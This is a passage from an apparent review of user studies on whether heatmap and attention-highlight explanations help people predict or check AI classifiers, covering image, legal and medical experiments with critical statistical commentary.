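
$$\text{JPT} + \text{JNT} = p + (1 - q) = 1 + (p - q)$$

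Akula and Zhu measure reliance by this sum, which is sensible because it rises only when people get better at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. In the invented example at the start, the heatmap made users accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and the sum was 120% with and without it.

Neither trust nor reliance differed significantly between the heatmap groups and the baseline. Two of the three alternatives, TCAV and CVE, did significantly better than the heatmaps. TCAV estimates how much a named concept, such as stripes, counts towards a label such as "zebra". CVE is a counterfactual explanation that shows what would have to change for the classifier to choose another label. The third alternative, CEM, identifies features whose presence or absence supports the label.

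The paper gives no percentages for trust, so it is unclear whether the heatmap groups matched the baseline or beat it by too little to detect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, groups of 20 could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. *CX-ToM* (2021) gives percentages for the same eight explanations, measured in a group of experts. Their justified trust was 28.1% without an explanation, 37.1% to 51.1% with the five heatmaps, and 55.1% to 64.5% with TCAV, CEM and CVE. The alternatives again scored higher than the heatmaps, but in this study every heatmap also beat the baseline.

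Akula and Zhu's students also rated their satisfaction with the explanations from 0 to 9:

| | Usefulness | Sufficiency | Appropriate detail | Confidence | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heatmaps (range) | 1.5–2.1 | 1.1–2.4 | 1.5–3.4 | 2.8–4.8 | 3.1–4.5 |
| TCAV | 7.4 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| CEM | 6.1 | 5.95 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| CVE | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

The gap in the first three columns is very large, but the differences in confidence and understandability were not significant. Akula and Zhu do not explain why people found an explanation so much more useful without finding it clearly easier to understand, which is strange. The experts in *CX-ToM* did not show the same gap. They rated TCAV 3.6 to 4.1 and the heatmaps 2.7 to 4.2.

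In another test, students rated the reliability of three networks of different quality. They saw only images that all three networks had labelled correctly, so they could not tell the networks apart by their labels. TCAV, CEM and CVE helped them recognise the better networks, but the heatmaps did not. A follow-up over several sessions found that reliance grew less with heatmaps than with no explanation, but it had only eight participants, too few to support the comparison.

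The paper's title goes beyond what the experiment tested. The five "attention based" explanations were all attribution methods: Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. VGG-16 is a convolutional network and has no attention weights to display. Akula and Zhu chose image classification because they believed that attention agrees well with feature importance there, but one of the two studies they cite for this is the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. The experiment provides evidence about attribution heatmaps but does not show whether attention can be an explanation.

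### Similar pictures instead of heatmaps

A much simpler alternative to a heatmap is to show people pictures that the classifier treats as similar. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay participants. They saw a picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Before each question, everybody saw a definition of the label and three random training pictures that the classifier had correctly given that label.

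One group saw only this. Three groups also saw a heatmap, which came from Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation (which searches for the limited area of the picture that best supports the label), or a separate network that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures with the predicted label that were most similar to the test picture in the classifier's internal representation. About half of the participants judged pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of animals and everyday objects, and the others judged dog breeds.

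| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct judgements | Dog breeds: correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, showing users similar pictures worked significantly better than showing them Grad-CAM heatmaps or a map of the eye-catching object. Grad-CAM did no better than the object map, even though that map contained no information about the classifier.

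One example suggests why the similar pictures helped. The classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the nearest training pictures showed lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so a user could see the mistake by comparing the pictures. The Grad-CAM map covered the bird, as it would have for a correct label. Ray and colleagues found the same problem with attention in VQA.

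With dog breeds, people shown similar pictures or extremal perturbation heatmaps were significantly less accurate than people shown no explanation. Similar pictures help only someone who can tell the breeds apart. Two thirds of the test pictures had wrong labels, so a person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the dog groups. Half of the wrongly labelled pictures were adversarial, meaning their pixels had been altered slightly to make the classifier fail. On the adversarial dog pictures, explanations of any kind tended to make people accept the wrong label.

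Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on unaltered pictures in their usual proportions, where most labels are right. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score would judge 84.8% of the labels correctly, and those with the best heatmap 88.8%. This is some evidence for heatmaps, but the map that ignored the classifier also improved accuracy, so much of the benefit may come from pointing people to the object to identify. On ordinary dog pictures, the heatmap groups did worse than a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence level, while people shown similar pictures as an explanation did slightly better than the rule (82.9% against 81.1%).

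Nguyen and colleagues then tested 11 machine learning experts on ImageNet pictures. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers call this difference significant, but a standard t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09. No expert worked without an explanation, so the study doesn't establish whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

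### Showing what happens when parts are hidden

Heatmaps are also poor at showing how regions work together. Suppose a classifier recognises a goldfinch with 95% confidence from its head alone or from its wing alone. Hiding either part changes nothing, but hiding both makes the prediction fail. A map that scores each region by the confidence lost when it is hidden would give both the head and the wing a score of zero. A gradient map might colour both, but it wouldn't show that either one is enough.

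Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, designed structured attention graphs to show such combinations. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that the classifier could recognise on their own. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole image and $f(N)$ is its confidence when only the patches in set $N$ are visible, each set had to satisfy

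$$f(N) \geq 0.9\, f(x)$$

They found such a set with at most 10 of the 49 patches for about 80% of ImageNet pictures. Nearly a third of the pictures had more than one set, even when any two sets could share at most one patch. The graph shows up to three of these sets at the top and, below each, the patches that remain after removing one at a time, with the classifier's confidence in each case. The method runs the classifier repeatedly with different patches visible and, despite its name, uses no attention weights.

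In the user study, 60 students in three groups each answered ten questions. Each question showed two copies of a picture with different parts hidden, and the student chose the one the classifier would be more confident about. They answered first without an explanation and then with a graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from I-GOS, another attribution method. Students with the graph got 8.6 of 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for I-GOS (p < 0.0001 for both comparisons).

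*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the same research group, reports that students' accuracy was 57% without an explanation and 86% with the graph. Both heatmaps lowered accuracy slightly, but not significantly. Guessing would score 50%, so students without an explanation knew very little about the classifier's behaviour, and the heatmaps did not help them. Students with heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, whereas those with graphs were less confident when they were wrong.

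The test suited the graph, though. The graph shows the classifier's confidence for many partly hidden versions of a picture, and students were questioned about other partly hidden versions of it. They could often find a similar case in the graph and read off the result. The study also used pictures with several sufficient sets of patches, for which a single heatmap is most likely to mislead. So the gain of 29 points shows that people can use this information about one image, not that they could predict the classifier's label for a new one.

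People also needed help finding the information. In an early version, they had to match the question to the right part of the graph themselves. They took 140% longer than without an explanation and were right only 66% of the time. The final version highlighted the relevant parts when a student clicked on an answer, but students still took about 70% longer than with a heatmap.

### Highlights designed to indicate the answer

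If people have trouble using a heatmap only because its scores are poor, a heatmap with perfect information should help them. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 43 people with machine learning experience. The researchers compared SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM with highlights they had designed to point to the right answer.

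In the first task, participants saw two models' predictions on 32 pictures. One model detected buses and trains. The other was meant to do the same, but the researchers had trained it on wrong labels, so it mostly detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants then chose which model was more likely to classify a new picture correctly. The designed highlights marked a vehicle or a rectangular area when a model reported a bus or train, and some other object when it did not. If both models gave the same answer, the more confident one received the brighter highlight. The difference between the two maps always indicated the better model for that picture.

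In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. The designed highlights gave only a general hint. A random scatter of colour meant that the model had found no bus or train, so blurring would not change its answer.

| Highlights | Shown during | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
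| SmoothGrad | Practice | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Designed | Practice | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Designed | Practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the first row was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. People who saw the designed highlights could have chosen the better model for every picture if they had worked out the rules, but they were right only 75.6% of the time. They interpreted the highlights in very different ways. One participant who had practised with them concluded that a model looks for long horizontal smears.

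This is weak evidence that the designed highlights had no effect, because each setting had only about six people. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 19 points or more in the first task, so the eight-point gain shown in the table for the designed highlights may be real. The study better supports the conclusion that people may fail to find the answer even when a heatmap contains it, at least if nobody explains the rules to them.

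Participants' written descriptions of the models show a similar gap between noticing a pattern and using it. With the designed highlights, 41.7% mentioned that one model misclassified cars as buses and trains, compared with 16.7% without highlights, but they did not choose significantly better. In the blurring task, 83.3% of those without highlights noticed that blurring never turned a "no" into a "yes", compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The colours may have distracted many of them from this simple rule, but the groups were too small to establish that.

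### Tasks in which heatmaps did help

The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed about 240 for each of three tasks, or 30 per group. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. Heatmaps were shown only with the studied pictures, so they could not reveal the labels of the new ones.

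One control group saw a map, calculated without the classifier, of the parts of each picture that naturally catch the eye. This serves much the same purpose as a control with randomly placed colours, which most studies lack.

In the first task, people predicted the output of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it sorted kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. Half of the labels that people saw in the first and third tasks were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help.

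Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps and averaged the result over the three rounds, so a score above 1 means that the heatmap helped. An asterisk marks a significant gain:

| Display during practice | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching parts (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
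| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (hiding parts) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last round of the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the labels, compared with 62.9% for people who had not seen heatmaps. The control map produced no such gain, so people must have learned from where the colours were. People can therefore learn something about a classifier from heatmaps that they can still use when the heatmaps are gone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who tested much smaller groups, had found no such effect with a VQA model.

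Colin and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by saying that a heatmap shows where in the image the classifier responds but not what it responds to there. If the heatmap highlights the snow instead of the dog, the location is enough to explain the prediction, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar, and the foxes had the most similar regions.

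The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways. Faithfulness explained the results less well. A common test of faithfulness removes the highlighted pixels and measures the drop in the classifier's score. Some of the methods that scored best on this test were among the least useful to people.

This account also fits most of the negative results. The birds in Akula and Zhu's study and the dogs in Nguyen and colleagues' study differ in details within the same regions, so a heatmap over the animal's head adds little. The account fits less well with Im and colleagues' first task, in which one model responded to cars and location should have been informative. But on that task, people who saw SmoothGrad only during practice, as in Colin and colleagues' design, scored 12 points higher than people without highlights (p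 = 0.074), so a larger study might have found a real benefit.

Researchers have also used heatmaps to find faults of this kind. The group that developed structured attention graphs applied a detailed attribution heatmap to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The heatmap sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image, while Grad-CAM's coarser map highlighted only the chest. The group then confirmed that the network could classify some patients from the characters alone.

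### Heatmaps that people can explore

Letting users adjust or test the heatmap might make some of these problems easier to solve. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people explanations of a bird classifier as heatmaps, lists of concepts or similar image regions. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider for hiding the less important parts, and the second showed the names of body parts when people pointed at the picture. The third let them change features such as the colour of a wing and see how the explanation and the predicted species changed.

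People preferred the version with names to the static one. Half of the 24 participants found the editing version overwhelming, but 20 considered it useful for understanding the classifier in general. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying another. Yet their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions.

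The study shows what people like and how they explore explanations, but not whether exploring makes them better at predicting what a classifier will do. The explanations were hand-drawn mock-ups, and participants only had to read off which parts of the bird were most and least important. The structured attention graphs provide stronger evidence that interaction matters, because removing their click-to-highlight function significantly lowered people's scores.

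Some newer studies also do not test prediction. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants named the object in a partly masked picture and chose the clearest heatmap. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. These tasks measure whether an explanation is easy to recognise.

### How far the results apply to attention heatmaps

None of these experiments displayed attention weights, so they can support conclusions about attention heatmaps only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for the negative results with similar-looking classes. An attention heatmap also gives each region a single shade, and a shade on a fox's ear is no more informative to the user when it comes from attention weights than when it comes from gradients. If Colin and colleagues are right about why heatmaps failed on those classes, attention heatmaps should fail for the same reason.

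The positive results apply less easily to attention heatmaps. A Grad-CAM map is specific to one label, such as "wolf", whereas attention weights are the same for every label. A classifier that relies on snow could also give the dog plenty of attention, and a user might miss the problem. Even among methods designed to measure importance, the benefit in the husky task ranged from 6% to 34%, so one can't guess how much attention heatmaps would help.

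An experiment could answer this fairly cheaply. Many newer image classifiers are transformers, which have attention weights, and Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method costs about $50 per task.

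## Attention highlights in legal reading and prediction

Three experiments with legal texts displayed attention weights, unlike the experiments on image classifiers. In two of them, the task involved finding passages in long documents, and people finished considerably faster with attention highlights. In the third, people had to make decisions, and the highlights did not demonstrably improve their speed or accuracy. The difference in tasks may matter, because a highlight can lead a reader to the right page without explaining anything about how the model works.

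### From a summariser's attention to blue shading

The two successful experiments used the same tool from Thomson Reuters, a legal information company. Its editors collect new court cases, which run from 10 to 100 pages, and write a short summary of what each plaintiff alleges. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained on 800,000 cases to draft these summaries. In a blind comparison, editors judged about 75% of its summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of summaries by other editors, so an editor still checks each draft.

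The network writes a summary one word at a time, and for each word it computes attention weights over the words of the case. If $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight on source word $j$ when the network writes summary word $t$, then a summary of $T$ words gives source word $j$ the average score

$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{tj}$$

Norkute and colleagues smoothed these scores over a moving window of five words and rescaled them so that the lowest score in each case became 0 and the highest 1. The resulting scores set the opacity of the blue shading behind each word. A page index used the same colours, based on each page's average score.

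Suppose a summary has 20 words, and the network gives the source word "mortgage" a weight of 0.8 when it produces one of them and almost none for the others. The average weight is 0.04, which smoothing spreads over five neighbouring words, leaving about 0.008 on each. These five words still stand out, because the scores add up to one and the average score in a 4,800-word text is only about 0.0002. But averaging hides which passage contributed to which summary word, so an editor who doubts one word of the summary can't look up its source. The rescaling also gives every case a darkest passage, even if little in the case was useful to the network.

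The network processes only the first 4,800 tokens of a case, about 19 pages at 250 words a page, and Norkute and colleagues set the scores of all later text to zero. Allegations usually come early, so the cut-off may seldom harm the summary. On screen, though, unprocessed text looks the same as text that the network processed but gave very little weight.

### A pilot with two editors

Norkute and colleagues tested the attention highlights on two editors, both trained lawyers who had used the editorial software for more than ten years and the machine summaries for about six months. Each editor checked and corrected 11 summaries with highlights and 11 without. Both worked through the same two batches in the same order, but one had highlights for the first batch and the other for the second. Each of the 22 cases therefore had one editing time with highlights and one without.

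Three weeks later, they did the same with 22 new cases and word-overlap highlights. These mark the sentences that share the most two-word sequences with the summary. The method does not use the network's attention, and it shades text in one colour or not at all.

| Median seconds per case | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, both editors | 82.89 | 147.95 |
| Attention, first editor | 73.3 | 131.7 |
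| Attention, second editor | 83.5 | 170.7 |
| Word overlap, both editors | 117.9 | 119.5 |
| Word overlap, first editor | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Word overlap, second editor | 129.5 | 128.0 |

The median time was 44% lower with attention highlights (p = 0.0018), and the median reduction per case was 37%. Word-overlap highlights made almost no difference (p = 0.56).

The times without highlights are a reason for caution in comparing the two kinds of highlight across rounds. Without highlights, the first editor took 131.7 seconds per case in the first round and 72.2 in the second. That drop of about 60 seconds is as large as the time saved by the attention highlights. The second round's cases were only about a page and a half shorter, but they may have been easier, or the editor may have become used to the test software. The second round may therefore have left less time for highlights to save. Giving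 the two editors highlights for opposite batches offers some protection within a round, but it doesn't make the two kinds of highlight comparable across rounds.

The pilot also did not measure whether the corrected summaries were right. At 250 words a page, a 16-page case has about 4,000 words, and reading it in 148 seconds would require reading about 1,600 words a minute, so the editors must have skimmed the cases whether or not they had highlights. The highlights may have shown them where to look or made them comfortable with looking less. All five authors worked at Thomson Reuters Labs, part of the company that owns the tool, which is another reason to want a larger and more independent test.

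### Why the editors trusted the summaries more

Both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries with attention highlights, and both were neutral about those with word-overlap highlights. The same network produced the summaries in both rounds, so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain this. The editors said that shades of blue across many words gave them the sense that the system had looked at the whole case, which made its mistakes seem more forgivable. The word-overlap display marked only one or a few passages, and they said each wrong one lowered their trust in it.

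The impression that the system had looked at everything is little evidence of a summary's quality. Softmax gives every word some weight, so pale shading can spread widely across the text whether the summary is good or bad. The impression was also false for any case longer than the cut-off.

One editor's comment shows how this could go wrong. A summary should normally mention any injuries the plaintiff is suing over. The editor saw none in the light blue text and felt confident that there were none, since any injuries would have been shaded. But the summary and the highlights come from the same computation, so if the network misses an injury, both are likely to omit it, and their agreement isn't an independent check.

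Norkute and colleagues think greater trust was probably one reason the editors worked faster. With word-overlap highlights, the editors felt they had to check both the summary and the highlighting. This explanation is worrying because an editor who checks less is more likely to miss a summary that needs more than minor edits. If a quarter of the network's summaries need that much editing, each batch of 11 probably contained two or three of them.

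The attention highlights also helped an editor notice and correct at least one error, in a summary that described an insurance case as a car accident case. The highlighted passages were mostly the right ones. As in the VQA experiments, the model had attended to the right evidence and still produced a wrong answer, but here the editor could compare the highlighted evidence with the summary. The editors also found details in the paler passages that they could add to summaries. They were much more enthusiastic than the medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study, who gave attention highlights low ratings for helpfulness.

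### An experiment with 206 law students

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested the same highlights on 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), one about race discrimination at work, one about a breach of a company's operating agreement, and one about debt collection. The students answered questions shown beside the text, with no time limit, and received $20 regardless of their speed or accuracy.

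The researchers randomly assigned the students to get no help from AI, a one-sentence machine summary, attention highlights, or both. Students with highlights alone took 941 seconds on average, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds of students without help (p = 0.01 in a t-test). Students with only a summary took about as long as those without help. Students with both were faster than those without help but slower than those with highlights alone. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that too much assistance can reduce the benefit, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference between highlights alone and highlights with a summary was significant only at p < 0.1.

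The 30% figure is imprecise too. With a p-value of 0.01, a difference of 397 seconds is about 2.6 standard errors, so the standard error is about 150 seconds. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 100 to 700 seconds, or from 7% to 52% of the time students took without help. The figure also compares the fastest of four groups with the slowest, which tends to exaggerate a difference. The researchers preregistered the study but did not predict which group would be faster, and they label these comparisons of completion times as post hoc, meaning that they were not in the registered plan. A strict correction for the six possible pairs of groups would raise the t-test's p-value to about 0.06.

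To see whether faster students did worse work, Nielsen and colleagues used several measures of quality:

| Measure | Intended to capture |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions with definite answers | Finding and remembering facts |
| Agreement that the plaintiff should win | Whether the AI shifted legal judgement |
| Length of the student's written reasons | Effort |
| Reading grade level of those reasons | Effort and precise language |
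| Word overlap between the reasons and the complaint | Effort put into rephrasing |
| Scrolling to the end of the complaint | Professional diligence |

None of these differed detectably between the groups. Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7%, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than half a standard deviation, or about seven percentage points. That margin is fairly wide, since students got only about one answer in seven wrong. Software calculated the three measures of the written reasons, and none assesses the legal reasoning itself, so an equally long and elaborate explanation could contain a worse argument.

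The experiment also used only complaints that the network had summarized well. Two lawyers had rated its summaries of 100 cases, and the researchers chose the three complaints from the 58 whose summaries both lawyers considered ready to publish. The results therefore don't show what happens when the network gets a case wrong and shades the wrong passages.

Two of the four authors worked at Thomson Reuters Labs, and the company provided the tool. ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, paid for the experiment under a contract that guaranteed the researchers' freedom to design, analyse and publish it, which made it more independent than the pilot.

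### Where the students spent their time

In an earlier paper on the same students, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) looked for changes in how the students read. They used software that recorded the first and last visible lines of the complaint every second, then calculated what share of the reading time each part of the text was on screen.

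The study compared students who saw only a summary with students who also saw highlights. The shares did not differ significantly for any of the three complaints (p = 0.3 to 0.5), and they did not closely follow the shading. Students with highlights moved through one complaint from beginning to end at a more uniform pace, but there was no clear change of this kind for the other two.

Nielsen and colleagues see the first result as encouraging, because the highlights apparently did not draw readers away from the rest of the document. But a share of time doesn't show how carefully somebody read. If two students each spend 10% of their reading time on a passage, and one reads for 1,338 seconds in total and the other for 941, the first spends 134 seconds on it and the second 94, which is 30% less. The software also could not record which of the visible lines a student was reading, so it would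 not have detected any jumps between shaded sentences on the same screen. Finally, the comparison leaves out the students who had highlights without a summary, who were the fastest.

### Finding a passage without understanding the model

A simple calculation shows how highlights can speed up a search even if they are often wrong. Suppose the answer to a question is on one of 16 pages, each equally likely. A reader who checks the pages in order will read 8.5 of them on average. Now suppose a model marks two pages, and the answer is on one of them 70% of the time. A reader who starts with the marked pages will need 1.5 pages on average if the answer is there. Otherwise, the reader goes through both marked pages and then an average of 7.5 of the remaining 14. The expected number of pages is

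$$0.7 \times 1.5 + 0.3 \times (2 + 7.5) = 3.9$$

The reader saves more than half the work without knowing why the model marked those pages. If the marks were no better than chance, the average would go back to 8.5, so even useless marks would add no work.

This works because readers can recognise the right passage when they reach it. The law students seem to have been able to do so. Among the 68 whom Nielsen and colleagues asked to rate their own performance, those who rated themselves higher had answered more accurately. A wrong highlight then wastes only a few seconds. But people who use a heatmap to decide whether a model's answer is right can't tell from the page that the heatmap has misled them. Photographs and short online comments also take little time to search, which may be why highlights had so little effect in many of the earlier experiments.

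Nielsen and colleagues doubt that the highlights worked by pointing to the answers. On questions whose answers were highlighted, students with highlights were no more accurate than students without them, and the pattern of their wrong answers was no different. But students without highlights could keep looking until they found the answer, so highlights that pointed to it would save time without raising accuracy. The researchers recorded when students answered each question, so a more direct test would be to check whether highlights saved more time on questions whose answers were highlighted than on other questions.

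They also considered whether highlights made students overconfident. The self-ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.2), but 68 students are too few to exclude a moderate effect. Any shading may also make a dense legal document easier to get through. Neither experiment included randomly placed highlights, which could have tested this.

The calculation above also assumes that the text contains the answer. To establish that a case mentions no injuries, a reader has to look through all 16 pages. A reader who stops after the two marked pages will miss any injury mentioned elsewhere, with no sign of the mistake. The law students' factual questions had answers in the text, so the experiment did not test this kind of search.

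Less careful readers may also stop too soon. Nielsen and colleagues first tried their task on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who finished very quickly, scrolled little and answered inaccurately even when paid for accuracy. The students' stable accuracy may therefore not carry over to people less interested in the work. Nielsen and colleagues also cite a study from outside the law, *Understanding the impact of highlighting in crowdsourcing tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019), which suggested that highlighting can lower the quality of people's work.

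### Highlights as support for a decision

In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the outcomes of legal cases and used its attention weights to highlight important text. The network could predict the outcomes, but in an evaluation with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of participants' decisions.

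This result does not necessarily conflict with the law students' time savings. If the four groups of students were about equal in size, the figures above imply that individual times had a standard deviation of about 750 seconds, a little under 60% of the average time without help. With that much variation, an experiment comparing two groups of 30 people would fail to detect a true saving of 30% almost half the time. Having each person work both with and without highlights would make the experiment more sensitive.

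However, highlights may help less with predicting outcomes than with summarising. A summariser has to find the passages that state the allegations in order to restate them. Thomson Reuters' network can also copy words directly from the source, and when it does, the attention weights are the probabilities of copying each word. Its attention is therefore closely tied to the content a reader wants. A network that predicts outcomes can succeed by using any pattern in the text that correlates with winning or losing, even one with no legal importance. A person who has found the important passage must also decide how the law applies to it, which is often harder than finding it.

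In a later paper, *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) writes that the attention approach "proved ineffective for decision support". That is a little stronger than a failure to demonstrate an improvement, but he also gives a reason to expect the approach to be ineffective. In his view, an explanation is useful to litigants and adjudicators only if its concepts have a legal meaning or describe the facts of the case. Quantities from inside a network, such as its connection weights, may help engineers check a system but probably mean little to the people who use it.

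He proposes splitting the prediction into two stages. In disputes over internet domain names, for example, a complainant must show, among other things, that the name is confusingly similar to a trademark. In the first stage, models read the case and predict 46 factual features, such as whether the domain name contains the entire trademark. In the second, another model predicts the outcome from those features. A user who disagrees with a prediction can check each feature against the text, and a complainant with a weak case can see which facts are missing.

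Unlike the feature, a highlight over the domain name would show that the name mattered but not what about it mattered. Colin and colleagues similarly distinguished where an image classifier responds from what it responds to there. This distinction does not establish whether people would make better decisions with such features. Branting bases his proposal on an analysis of the tasks that litigants and adjudicators face, and he acknowledges that research on legal decision support includes very few studies of what help litigants without a lawyer need.

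## Medical experts' ratings of attention highlights

The five medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study did not find attention highlights helpful, although highlights helped some legal readers work faster. The experts sorted research abstracts by type of study and rated the highlights after each abstract. They rated every visual style low and bars lowest, even though people can usually compare lengths more precisely than shades of colour. Bars also removed one source of error in experiments on how people read such displays.

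### Sorting abstracts with a model's help

Doctors who base their decisions on published evidence need to know what kind of study an article describes, because systematic reviews and randomised trials provide stronger evidence than most other designs. Carvallo and colleagues built a browser extension that added a model's suggestions to the pages of Epistemonikos, a non-profit platform that many physicians use to find such evidence.

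The model was XLNet, a transformer that the researchers had fine-tuned on 399,737 articles. It assigned each article one of five labels: systematic review, broad synthesis, randomised trial, non-randomised trial or excluded. On 18,854 other articles, its average F1 score was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for BERT, although its scores were lower for broad syntheses (0.81) and randomised trials (0.86).

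Each expert labelled 200 abstracts. The page showed the model's label, the probability that the model gave it, and the abstract in one of four displays:

- plain text
- a background colour that was darker behind words with more attention
- text that was itself darker for words with more attention and paler for the rest
- a horizontal bar under each word, longer for words with more attention

After each abstract, the expert rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighted words were. In a second phase, the experts could pick a display or turn the highlights off. The paper does not report their choices, which would have been a good test of whether they wanted highlights at all.

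| Type of article | Bars | Displays rated more helpful than bars |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 1.75 | Background colour (2.58) |
| Broad synthesis | 1.57 | Background colour (2.32), text brightness (2.12) |
| Randomised trial | 1.62 | Text brightness (2.34) |
| Non-randomised trial | 1.63 | Background colour (2.09), text brightness (2.03) |

All these averages are below 3, the middle of the scale. The experts' ratings of the model's probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, whichever display they saw.

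This gap is not surprising. The model is usually right, and the experts could use the probability beside its label to judge how far to rely on the label. The highlights marked words in a short text that the experts could read for themselves. But a high rating for the probability doesn't show that it improved their decisions, because an expert who simply accepted confident labels would probably also have called it helpful.

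The low ratings for highlights are hard to attribute to attention. The experts saw no random highlights or highlights from another method for comparison, so they may have disliked the words that attention selected or coloured abstracts in general.

### Workload

The experts also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. These are the average scores:

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
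|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Carvallo and colleagues treat a higher score as better for performance and worse for every other measure. The experts rated background colour as the least demanding display, but they found plain text the least frustrating and were most satisfied with their own work when using it. The researchers suggest that the experts were used to plain text from the ordinary Epistemonikos site. Text brightness may have felt harder because it makes most of the abstract paler and so harder to read.

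The scores varied a great deal, with standard deviations from 11 to 31 points, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. The largest gap in frustration, between bars and plain text, is 21.6 points. If each expert completed the questionnaire once per display, and one treats the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of that gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{21.66^2 + 16.44^2}{5}} \approx 12.2$$

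The gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, which is too small to be convincing with five people. The nine-point advantage of background colour over plain text in mental demand is even less convincing.

### What five raters can show

The study included a thousand labelled abstracts, but only five people produced the ratings. Carvallo and colleagues analysed the ratings with a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether average ratings differ by type of article and by display. The analysis apparently treats every rating as independent, although one expert may give mostly 1s and another mostly 3s.

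The formula used earlier for repeated trials shows how much this matters. If only a tenth of the variation in ratings lies between experts, 1,000 ratings from five people carry about as much information about the average expert's opinion as

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 199 \times 0.1} \approx 48$$

independent ratings. Asking the same five experts about thousands more abstracts would never raise this above 50. More experts would help much more than more abstracts.

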